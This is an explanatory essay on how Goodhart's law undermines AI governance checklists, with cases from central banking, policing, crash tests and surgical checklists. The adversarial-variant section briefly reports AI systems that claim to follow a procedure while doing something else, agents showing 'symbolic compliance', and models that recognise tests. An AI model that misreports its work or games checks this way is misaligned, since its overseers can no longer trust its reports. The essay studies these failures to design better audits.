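# Goodhart's law in AI governance checklists: how compliance metrics replace their goals, and how to design against it

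## What governance checklists measure and how they lose their purpose

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody uses it to steer or judge people. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 while discussing central banks. Others have since applied the idea to schools, police forces, hospitals and research funding. It matters for AI governance because much of that governance relies on checklists, which are lists of requirements that a reviewer can mark as met or not met. A company can meet every requirement and still release a system that harms people.

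Take an invented example. A company is about to release a general-purpose AI assistant, and it knows that some customers will use the assistant to sort job applications. Before release, a product manager has to complete this form:

| Checklist item | What the item stands for |
|---|---|
| Bias test run | Applicants of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups get fair treatment |
| Human reviewer assigned | Somebody notices wrong decisions and reverses them in time |
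| Red-team report filed | Testers who attacked the system on purpose found its weaknesses, and the company fixed them |
| Dangerous-capability score below the limit | The assistant gives no serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or building a weapon |
| Monitoring plan attached | The company hears quickly about harm after release and can stop it |
| Release approval signed | A person with the power to say no has weighed the evidence |

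The right-hand column lists goals, the outcomes the form is meant to bring about. The left-hand column lists proxies, which a reviewer can observe and use in place of the goals. The signature at the bottom is an attestation, a signed statement that somebody has met a requirement.

Each item on the form is reasonable, because anyone can check whether a file exists, while nobody can observe the goals on release day. Most of the harm or benefit lies months ahead and falls on people outside the company. But Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, and that where people disagree about the goal, there may be no metric that suits them all. For example, an employer, a rejected applicant and a statistician may each mean something different by fair treatment. All three can accept a form with the item "bias test run" without agreeing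 on what fair treatment means.

Real lists of this sort come from several places:

- Laws, such as the EU AI Act, with its requirements for high-risk systems, and New York City's rule on bias audits of hiring software.
- Certifiable standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work and against which an outside body can certify it.
- Frontier safety frameworks, the policies that AI developers publish for assessing and managing severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one.
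- Internal release reviews, like the invented one above, which outsiders seldom see.

A company can be fined for failing a legal requirement and can lose its certificate for failing a certification audit, while failing its own review may cause no more than a delay. All three kinds of checklist use proxies.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, which they hoped would be easier to manage. There are several ways to count money, and each country chose the count that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have disturbed them anyway, but he found it remarkable that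 the breakdown seemed worst in the counts that the banks had chosen as targets.

Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper on British monetary management as the first to refer to the law. Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. It is a law in name only, and its standing depends on the cases people have collected since.

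Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the law with wedding rings. Suppose that ring sales predict the number of births a year or so later, because many couples buy rings, marry and have children. A government that wanted fewer births might then restrict ring sales, but couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. The pattern would break without anyone cheating, because the new policy removed the conditions it depended on. The economist Robert Lucas made much the same argument more formally. In Steele's account, Lucas's argument still lets forecasters build people's likely reactions into their analysis before a policy changes, and people who write checklists can try to do the same.

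Manheim credits the American social scientist Donald Campbell, who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, with seeing the problem first. Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activities it is meant to track.

Campbell's police example shows both effects. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could inflate the rate by not recording complaints, or by recording them only once the case was solved. The pressure could also distort justice itself, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose work Campbell drew on, believed that many of these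 confessions were false.

Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Although the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while almost nothing had depended on the census until shortly before he wrote. On this account, the pressure on a figure comes from what depends on it, and safeguards may not be enough to offset that pressure. Campbell took the evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

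The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, was writing about the audit of British universities, and FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, ties the sentence to examination results. The more everyone expects an upper-second degree, the less that grade distinguishes one student from another. Strathern also observed that audit in higher education was less about students' education than about the institution's provision for it. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that an AI company has a monitoring plan is checking the company's provision for safety rather than safety itself.

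The three statements differ in what they say goes wrong, though people often use them interchangeably. Goodhart was concerned that a relationship that held in past data would stop holding, so the policymaker could no longer infer one quantity from the other. Campbell was concerned with how people behave and with damage to the activity being measured. Strathern's wording leaves out the statistics and the damage, and replaces Goodhart's "tend to" with certainty.

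Taken literally, Goodhart's law is not always true. Mari and Ruffini (2018), in *An analysis of Goodhart’s law toward a shared conceptual framework of measurement*, give the example of a thermostat, where room temperature is the target but the thermometer still measures it accurately. They propose that the law holds when those being measured know they are being measured, can change in response, and have an interest in doing so. None of these conditions applies to a heating system, but all three apply to a company that has to complete a form before a release date.

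The conditions are a good guide when people react to a measure, but a proxy can also fail when nobody reacts to it. In Manheim's basketball example, height correlates with skill, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. A scout who selects on height alone will therefore choose badly, even though nobody has changed their height in response. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort such failures into four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

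None of the three authors had AI checklists in mind, but a ticked box does rest on a statistical regularity. Suppose that while bias tests were voluntary, most companies that ran them worried about bias and fixed what they found. A tick beside "Bias test run" would then have been a reasonable sign of a fairer system. Once every company must run a test, a company that buys the cheapest one and does not read the result can also tick the box, so a reviewer learns much less from the same tick.

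### How a company can meet an item and miss the goal

In the simplest failure, the form records a practice that nobody carries out. Organisation theorists call this policy–practice decoupling. For example, the human reviewer on the invented form may be a real person with the right training who also has another full-time job and never opens the queue.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains, without assuming dishonesty, why an organisation's formal rules can diverge from its work. Organisations adopt departments, procedures and professional titles partly because laws, courts and public opinion treat these as marks of a proper organisation. Having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. But general rules can conflict with the needs of particular tasks, and managers who enforced every rule strictly would keep exposing those conflicts.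 Instead, they keep the rules and the work separate by delegating the work to professionals, inspecting it lightly, and describing their aims in terms that results cannot easily contradict (one of the paper's examples is "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies help maintain this separation by accepting credentials at face value, because that is more stable than inspection.

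This theory was supported by illustrations, and it left open how often gaps between policy and practice are deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned.

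A company can also follow a rule faithfully without achieving the rule's purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012) call this means–ends decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. In the invented company, engineers might carefully run the bias test on every version, but use sample applications that look nothing like the ones employers receive. An auditor who compares the policy with the practice will find no fault, yet applicants may still get unfair treatment.

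Bromley and Powell argue, from a review of existing research, that this gap has become more common and more consequential than the older one, as demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies say. They expect trouble where the link between means and ends is hard to see, because organisations there try to monitor and evaluate activities whose effects they cannot trace. As a result, these organisations develop more complex internal structures, constantly reform themselves, and often divert resources from their core goals. AI safety looks like such a field, since nobody can yet say very precisely how much a given test or review lowers the chance of serious harm.

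The difference matters to anyone enforcing a checklist, because stricter inspection can close a gap between policy and practice, but if the procedure itself doesn't work, it only makes people follow that procedure more closely. Finding out that a procedure doesn't work takes an outcome measure, which is a direct measurement of the goal or of harm, made separately from the compliance process. In this case, it might be a study of which applicants employers rejected and why.

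The remaining failure is psychological. Managers lose sight of what a measure represents and act as though the measure were the thing itself, which the accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler named surrogation. A manager who wants satisfied customers comes to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Similarly, the product manager hears that older applicants are complaining, sees a good bias score on the invented form, and concludes that the complaints must be mistaken.

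Pay makes surrogation worse, but Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that people went on treating the measure as the goal after the incentive was removed, even when doing so left them worse off. A later study, on which Tayler also worked, found that giving managers a measure can be enough to cause surrogation, even with no reward attached. Paying people on several measures of a strategy instead of one seems to reduce the extra effect of pay, and managers who helped choose the strategy seem less prone to surrogation. Joining the discussion without a say in the choice did not appear to have the same effect. A company that gives its engineers a finished checklist, with no part in deciding what it is for, therefore runs some risk of surrogation even if it attaches no bonus.

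### Where bad faith comes in

The same ticked item can have quite different histories. Suppose the form says "red-team report filed". The manager may have lied by signing even though no red team tested the system. The other possibilities don't require dishonesty. The testers may have had two days instead of two weeks, because another launch took the staff, and written up what they managed. They may have followed the full procedure, which covers only attacks in English. Or the report may be excellent and list six serious weaknesses, but the manager may have filed it unread, sincerely believing that a system with a red-team report is secure.

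Gaming means improving the proxy by methods that do not serve the goal, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Campbell described a school programme in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions that were going to be on it. When this came out, they argued that they had met the agreed goal, which was by definition a higher score on that test. Most people thought this was a scandal, but Campbell added that nobody had settled whether coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests was acceptable. AI developers can face the same uncertainty when they prepare a model for a safety test whose style they know.

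Punishing false statements will deter the manager who signs for work that nobody did. It won't prevent sincere mistakes or procedures that fail, and a reviewer who looks only for fraud may miss both. Some gaps between the form and the work may also be worth keeping. Meyer and Rowan held that the confidence people show in a decoupled organisation is "in no way fraudulent". Staff who believe in the organisation often make things work informally where the official rule does not fit, and inspection can lower their morale by implying that they may be incompetent or dishonest. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether such organisations do better or worse overall. A red-teamer who abandons a useless script to follow a promising lead departs from policy but probably makes the system safer.

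The people who check compliance also have an interest in good results. In his later account, Goodhart noted that authorities who set a target often want to show that it has been reached, so they may hold back from acting on manipulation they notice. A safety team that tells the board how many releases passed review, or a regulator that publishes a compliance rate, has the same reason not to examine the ticked items too closely.

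## Linking each checklist item to its goal and predicting how it will fail

Ticking a checklist item improves safety only if it leads to the item's goal through a series of steps, and anyone who writes a checklist should write down those steps first. Evaluators of public programmes call this account a theory of change, and Manheim recommends it for catching measures that correlate with a goal without causing it.

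Four steps are usually enough to link a governance checklist item to its goal: the item on the form, the evidence a reviewer will accept, the behaviour behind that evidence, and the goal. Moving from one step to the next requires an assumption, and the writer has to ask how it could be false.

### One item followed to its goal

Written out in full, the chain for "Bias test run" on the invented release form looks like this:

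1. Item: somebody has run a bias test on the assistant.
2. Evidence: a report shows that the assistant shortlists applicants of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups at similar rates.
3. Behaviour: the assistant judges applicants by their qualifications, and engineers correct it where it does not.
4. Goal: applicants get fair treatment from the employers who use the assistant.

The step from item to evidence fails if the test could not have detected bias. A test with ten résumés, or with hints of ethnicity too faint to have an effect, will find no bias in almost any system. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three language models, notes that studies of hiring bias rarely confirm that their tests can detect it. A reviewer could ask the company to build a known bias into a copy of the assistant and show that the test detects it.

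Equal shortlisting rates are weaker evidence of how a screener behaves than they appear, because a screener that chose at random would also produce them. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight commercial AI platforms and found that some models that appeared unbiased relied on matching keywords and could not evaluate a résumé in any depth. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and recommends that audits check competence as well as bias.

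Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, designed a test that does both. They used 186 real job descriptions to generate pairs of résumés. In some pairs, one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. In others, the candidates were equally qualified but their résumés signaled different races and sexes. A valid screener should pick the better candidate in the first kind of pair and decline to choose in the second. The coin-tosser, which scores perfectly on equal rates, would pick the better candidate only half the time.

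Nine language models chose the better candidate much more often than chance, but in many cases no more than 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the best, did so in 96% of pairs. The models did not reliably abstain when candidates were equally qualified, and a few favoured Black and female candidates for some occupations. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and larger, newer ones tended to do better, so current models may well score higher. Castleman and colleagues treat a high score as necessary for a valid screener, but do not claim that it is enough.

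Even a screener that passes its test may not lead to fair treatment. An employer may use it for a kind of job the test didn't cover, or overrule it for some applicants and not others. The best measurements of this last step, from test result to real outcome, come from road safety. From 1994, cars sold in the United States had to pass a side-impact test with a single crash-test dummy representing an average man of the mid-1960s. UCLA Anderson Review's *In Car Safety, Why Some Companies Merely Meet a Standard* describes strategy researcher Jane Wu's analysis of more than 29,000 real crashes between 1991 and 2007. After the rule, the risk of death fell by about 72% for people of roughly the dummy's size and by about 41% for everyone else.

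Some manufacturers had a record of fixing safety problems before the government forced them to, and had strong expertise in measurement. Their cars cut deaths by about 54% across all body types. Manufacturers with neither trait cut deaths by around 63% among people who matched the dummy, but showed no statistically significant improvement for anyone else. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so these traits may not explain the whole gap. Every firm passed the same test and made stronger cars, so the chain failed only at its last step, from stronger cars to fewer deaths, and only for some passengers.

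The goal should therefore name the people it covers. US officials approved a crash-test dummy modelled on a woman only in November 2025, although women are 73% more likely than men to be injured in a head-on crash (Fortune, 2025). On the release form, "applicants get fair treatment" might become "applicants from every group that applies to our customers get fair treatment, in every language they apply in".

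Once the chain is written down, Manheim suggests pre-gaming, in which the designers imagine how people will exploit a measure before they adopt it. It resembles a pre-mortem, where a team assumes that its project has failed and works out why. Manheim warns against trying to close every gap by prescribing exact methods. A school that counts hours in the classroom discourages teachers from preparing lessons, but if it then adds a requirement for each useful activity, teachers can no longer choose the ones that help their pupils most. Manheim also advises spending time on a measure in proportion to its importance and the chance of manipulation, so a minor item may need only a few minutes of pre-gaming.

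### Regressional: a high score is partly luck

Knowing the general ways a proxy can diverge from its goal helps predict how a chain will break. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal and therefore permits every option that scores above a cutoff, which is also how a pass mark works. Their four variants of Goodhart's law are four reasons the score may then stop tracking the goal.

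The regressional variant arises because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for error in the score's favour. Suppose that

score = goal + error

where the goal and the error are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A system scores 2. Since the goal and the error have the same distribution, neither is likelier to have contributed the larger share. Their expected contributions are equal and must add up to 2, so the expected value of the goal is 1.

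When the error is larger or smaller than this, the score has to shrink by a different amount. With both means at zero, the rule is

expected goal = score × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error)

which is a simple case of a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an imperfect score. If the error has a variance of 3, a score of 2 implies an expected goal of only 0.5. If better testing brings the variance of the error down to 0.25, the same score implies 1.6.

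Suppose a company tests twenty versions of its assistant, releases the one with the best safety score and publishes that score. Even if nobody cheated, that version would probably score lower on a repeat of the test with fresh questions. In the first model above, a version that scored 2 would score 1 on average the second time. The company still chose the right version, because the expected value of the goal rises with the score at every level. But it would be wrong to believe the published score, and that mistake matters most when the version passed by a small margin.

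Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable because every inexact measure produces it. A checklist writer can reduce it by asking for a more precise test and correct for it by requiring a second test of the version the company chooses.

### Extremal: the old relationship stops holding

The extremal variant occurs when selection pushes the score into a range where nobody has checked it against the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. A simple rule may be accurate enough for ordinary cases but wrong for unusual ones, or the relationship between score and goal may change beyond some point, as when the wind blows harder than a wind gauge can register. In a simple model of the second cause, the goal equals the score plus one constant below a boundary and the score plus a much lower constant above it, so nobody could predict the drop from data below the boundary.

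Suppose a form records the share of dangerous requests that an assistant refuses. Among ordinary assistants, a higher share may well indicate a safer product. An assistant that refuses almost everything gets the best score, but its users will switch it off or move to a less careful one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments that trained language models to raise a proxy score while tracking a second, "gold" score that stood in for the true goal. Both scores rose at first, but with further training the gold score fell while the proxy kept rising. Simple regressional error cannot explain this. The paper attributes it mainly to the extremal variant and gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the data used to build the proxy, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

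### When stricter selection gains nothing

Whether a stricter pass mark leads to safer systems depends on how often the test makes very large errors. Even when systems do become safer, the improvement may be smaller than the scores suggest.

In another invented case, the goal is again standard normal, and the score equals the goal, except that one system in a thousand gets ten extra points because the test questions leaked into its training data. With a pass mark of 2, the systems that pass have an average goal value of about 2.3. If the regulator raises the pass mark to 5, that average drops almost to zero, which is the average for all systems. Hardly any system is good enough to score 5 on merit, so nearly all the systems that pass are ones that got the extra points.

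In that example a pass mark well above 10 would begin to work again. With a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values become rare only slowly, there is always a larger fluke to be had. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that as the pass mark rises without limit, the average goal value among the systems that pass returns to the average among all systems. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, since the selection ends up achieving nothing. The proof needs these assumptions:

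- The goal and the error are independent.
- The goal has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors add up to something huge, one of them is probably huge by itself.
- Very high values of the goal are much rarer than equally high values of the error. (Formally, the ratio of the goal's tail to the error's tail must still go to zero after multiplication by some power of the score greater than one.)

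If the error is sufficiently light-tailed, and the goal is still independent of it and has no upper bound, stricter selection instead raises the average goal value without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also assume for most of their results that the goal and the error are independent, but they study particular distributions. In one case, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution) with finite variance. As selection tightens, the expected value of the goal first rises, then falls sharply to its level with no selection. During the fall, higher scores among the top candidates go with worse outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, as distinct from the weak form, in which further selection is useless but not harmful.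 If the goal has the heavier tail, a high score remains an excellent guide to the goal.

They also roughly estimate how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and goal, which most people would call excellent, selecting fewer than about half the candidates may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and selecting only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

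Kwa and colleagues say that their assumption that error is independent of the goal seems to fail in practice. They mention that even light-tailed errors can ruin selection if they depend on the goal. If a test misjudges only middling systems, the highest scores will come mostly from those systems. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selection still raises the goal. But in a heavy-tailed example where the largest errors tend to belong to the worst options, strict selection drives the expected goal to its minimum. That could happen in governance if the least safe systems also had the most misleading test results.

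We don't know how far this applies to real checklists. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Release tests may have different errors. The theorems also describe very strict selection, and a pass mark that most systems clear is not strict. But a company that tries thousands of settings and keeps the best-scoring one is selecting very strictly, however low the pass mark. In either case, an extremely high score is a good reason to inspect the test before approving the system.

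Manheim suggests using a measure as a minimum standard instead of something to maximise, which removes much of the pressure towards extremes. But organisations may then do only what the standard requires. When regulators capped the hours airline crews could work, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could, and some crews may have ended up more tired than before.

### Causal: the document without the practice

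Requiring a document that usually accompanies good practice may not produce the practice, just as requiring a bias test may not make a system fairer. Suppose 50 of 100 AI companies take safety seriously and monitor their systems after release, and the other 50 do neither. Forty of the serious companies have written a monitoring plan, and so have ten of the others. A regulator finds that 80% of the 50 companies with plans monitor their systems, and makes a plan compulsory. All 100 companies then have a plan, but still only 50 monitor their systems.

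The rule increased the number of plans but did not change the attitude that had led companies to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and classify it as causal, because the regulator's own action breaks the relationship.

Another causal failure occurs when someone changes a step between the goal and the measure. If fewer harmful answers lead to fewer complaints, a form might record the number of complaints. Making users go through three extra screens before they can complain will lower that number without making any answer less harmful.

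The result can be worse than no change. In Manheim's example, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so awards marks for questions. Pupils then ask questions to earn marks, and those questions get in the way of learning.

A compulsory document can still change what a company does. A company that has to name the person who answers alarms at night may discover that it has nobody, and hire someone. A regulator could test whether requiring a plan leads to monitoring by introducing the requirement for some companies first and comparing the share that monitor in each group. If the plan makes no difference, the checklist item should require evidence that is hard to produce without monitoring, such as the record of a drill in which staff responded to a simulated alarm by withdrawing the system.

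### Adversarial: gaming by the company or by its AI

In the adversarial variant, an agent with different goals from the regulator's exploits the choice of measure. In a simple version,

score = goal + Y

where Y is something that the regulator overlooked because it never used to vary, such as how familiar a system is with the format of the test. The score tracked the goal while nobody had a reason to change Y. Once approval depends on the score, raising Y becomes attractive, especially where it costs less than raising the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the version with incentives a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, about colonial India. British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

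The agent may be the regulated company. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives the example of classifiers that are tuned to select different groups at equal rates but still discriminate through stand-ins for group membership. A hiring tool might use postcodes in this way. A company could also equalise the rates by shortlisting the strongest men and a random selection of women, many of whom would do badly at interview.

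The agent may also be the AI system, even when everybody at the company is sincere. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) examines systems that say they will follow a procedure and then do something else. For example, a model may say it will read each file individually and then process all of them in one batch. The text is the same either way, and nine human raters could not reliably tell from it which had happened. The paper proposes auditing the record of the tools the system used. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites similar work by Botelho and Wang, who use the term "symbolic compliance" for AI agents that learn to satisfy fairness only on the surface.

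A checklist writer needs to keep these cases apart because the same repair will not fix both. The threat of a fine may stop a company from coaching its system for the test, but it does much less if the system has fooled the company too, unless the company can find out. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out cases where a model manipulates a proxy on purpose, because the models of the time were too weak to do so. It is no longer safe to assume that models are too weak, now that some can recognise tests.

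Adding measures can help against either kind of gaming. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes separate minimum standards, so that a good fairness score cannot make up for poor human control. But Manheim points out that extra measures add little if the same trick defeats all of them. Testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat in every exam. Keeping test details secret or randomising them makes gaming harder, though secrets leak over time and both methods can seem unfair to the people being judged.

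### What the four variants leave open

A single failure can belong to several variants. Suppose the company tries 500 wordings of the assistant's instructions and ships the one with the most equal selection rates. Some of that result is luck, which makes the failure regressional. The failure is also extremal if the winning wording is an odd one that makes the assistant choose almost at random, and adversarial if the engineers knew this and shipped it anyway. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the variants often occur together, and they describe an adversarial agent as working by causing or worsening the other three.

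The crash-test dummy case is hard to classify for a similar reason. A manufacturer that strengthened its cars only for the dummy may have been exploiting the test, or may have believed that protecting the dummy meant protecting everyone. Wu's crash data cannot show which. Testing with several body sizes would help in either case, so a regulator can often choose a fix without knowing the manufacturer's motive.

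Measurements may not separate the variants either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had both the proxy and the gold score for every model, but says causal failures would have looked much like regressional ones in its data. Researchers also use the labels loosely. *The Compliance Gap* calls its finding regressional, although a system that says one thing and does another looks closer to the adversarial variant. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), on AI systems for financial decisions, also uses "regressional", for a proxy and a goal with common causes that "break down outside the training distribution". In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, that mixes the causal and extremal variants.

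The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines Goodhart's law more narrowly than the taxonomy does. It covers only what actors do when metrics become targets for compliance, which leaves out failures that happen without gaming. Whether the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law is also debatable. In the normal model, the score is imperfect from the start and each extra point still adds the same amount to the expected goal, so nothing collapses.

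Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sets out a rival scheme based on a colleague's ideas. It treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about cause and effect, and classifies the mistake by whether it concerns which things affect which, how strongly they do so, or how much chance is involved. This scheme suits someone drawing the chain from item to goal, because they can check each step for all three kinds of mistake. The four variants are more convenient once a checklist is in use and something looks wrong. The table below can help a reviewer decide where to look, but neither scheme gives the probability of a failure or the harm it would do. A single item may need more than one of the table's repairs.

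| Variant | Warning sign | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Scores fall when testers repeat the test with fresh questions | Use a more precise test, discount high scores, and retest the version that the company chose |
| Extremal | A score lies outside the range in which anyone has compared scores with outcomes | Compare them again in the new range, and use the score as a minimum standard instead of a ranking |
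| Causal | More companies meet the item, but the outcome measure does not move | Ask for evidence that is hard to produce without the practice, and try the requirement on some companies first |
| Adversarial, by the company | Results are much better on the announced test than on an unannounced one | Vary the test, use independent testers, and add measures that the same trick cannot defeat |
| Adversarial, by the AI system | The system's account of its work does not match the record of its actions | Check the record of actions instead of the account, and correct the system's training |

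## Choosing what a rule demands: an action, a result or an argument

Many of these repairs change what the company has to show a reviewer. "Monitoring plan attached", on the invented release form, asks for a document. Its writer could have asked for one of these instead:

- An action: two engineers read a random sample of 200 conversations every working day.
- A result: the company withdraws a harmful feature within 24 hours of the first credible complaint.
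- An argument: the company works out how the assistant could harm people after release, chooses its own ways of noticing and stopping that harm, and explains to a reviewer why they are good enough.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a firm's work into three stages at which a regulator can intervene: planning, acting and producing outputs. Rules about acting are technology-based, a term that covers working methods as well as equipment. Rules about outputs are performance-based. Management-based rules require the firm to plan how it will meet a public goal, but leave it some freedom over the means. For example, American meat plants have to identify the points where contamination could enter, set a limit for each point and keep records showing they stayed within it. Some management-based rules require a regulator to approve the plan, while others only require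 the firm to have one.

| What the rule demands | What a reviewer has to check | How a company can game it | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action | Whether staff did it, which is cheap if the action leaves a trace | Do it carelessly, or record it without doing it | Firms are alike, and somebody has shown that the action works |
| A result | A measurement, which is cheap if the result appears soon and in one place | Improve only the cases that the regulator measures | The regulator can measure the result before much harm is done |
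| An argument | The reasoning and its evidence, which takes an expert with access to the system | Start from the conclusion and leave out awkward hazards | Firms differ widely, and results are hard to measure |

Where a regulator can measure results cheaply, Coglianese and Lazer see little reason to dictate methods, because firms can usually find cheaper methods themselves. But even a good rule that demands a result depends on what it measures. The American side-impact standard let manufacturers design their cars as they liked, and some protected only passengers built like the crash-test dummy.

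Result rules work badly for rare disasters. A system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one. A regulator who waits for results will therefore approve many dangerous systems and identify them only after they cause harm. Advanced AI products also vary widely, so they seem to meet Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for management-based rules. But the lack of a good measurement also makes it hard for a reviewer to tell a sound argument from a fluent one.

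Management-based rules can still work. Coglianese and Starobin argue in their chapter *Management-Based Regulation* (2020) that firms can use their freedom to reach the intended results more cost-effectively. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear studied American states that required factories to plan how to reduce pollution. Based on the factories' own reports, those under these laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than would otherwise be expected, although the effect seemed to fade after about six years.

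### An action: the surgical safety checklist

The best-studied checklist of actions is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms who the patient is and where the surgeon will cut, checks that the patient has had antibiotics if they need them, and counts the sponges. Team members also introduce themselves by name and say what they expect to go wrong.

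Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

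Observers also recorded whether teams took six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and monitoring the patient's blood oxygen. Teams took all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. Outcomes improved a good deal even though teams still skipped at least one step for many patients. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate over whether the improvement came from the checklist itself or from an accompanying change in hospital culture.

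Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt a surgical checklist and made them publish how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The hospitals reported very high compliance. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

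One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without doing the work. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that the surgeon Lucian Leape, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, thought it unlikely that compliance was as high as hospitals said. Direct observation elsewhere makes this plausible. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy et al., 2012) describes 142 observed operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist before the incision. No team carried out all 13 items, and the average was 4.

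The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so anything else that improved during those months would have looked like an effect of the checklist. Staff knew they were being studied, and the researchers had trained them and given them feedback. In the four hospitals in richer countries, the ones most like Ontario's, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

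The Ontario study may also have missed a modest benefit. Its results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. That range rules out a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller but worthwhile improvement. If the drop from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. Three months may also be too short for surgical teams to change how they work. Ontario had no comparison group either.

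Later studies mostly support the checklist where hospitals put real effort into introducing it. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals began to use it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. In *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, Haynes and colleagues (2017) evaluated a voluntary programme of training and support that 14 South Carolina hospitals completed. Between 2010 and 2013, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at those hospitals but did not change significantly at the state's other hospitals. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may be better run to begin with, so the programme may not account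 for all of the improvement.

A reported compliance rate may hide careless work, so a hospital or regulator learns more by watching a small random sample of operations than by collecting a form for every operation. To check the rule about reading 200 conversations a day, a reviewer could likewise sit with the engineers for a morning, or plant a few harmful conversations in the sample and see whether anyone reports them.

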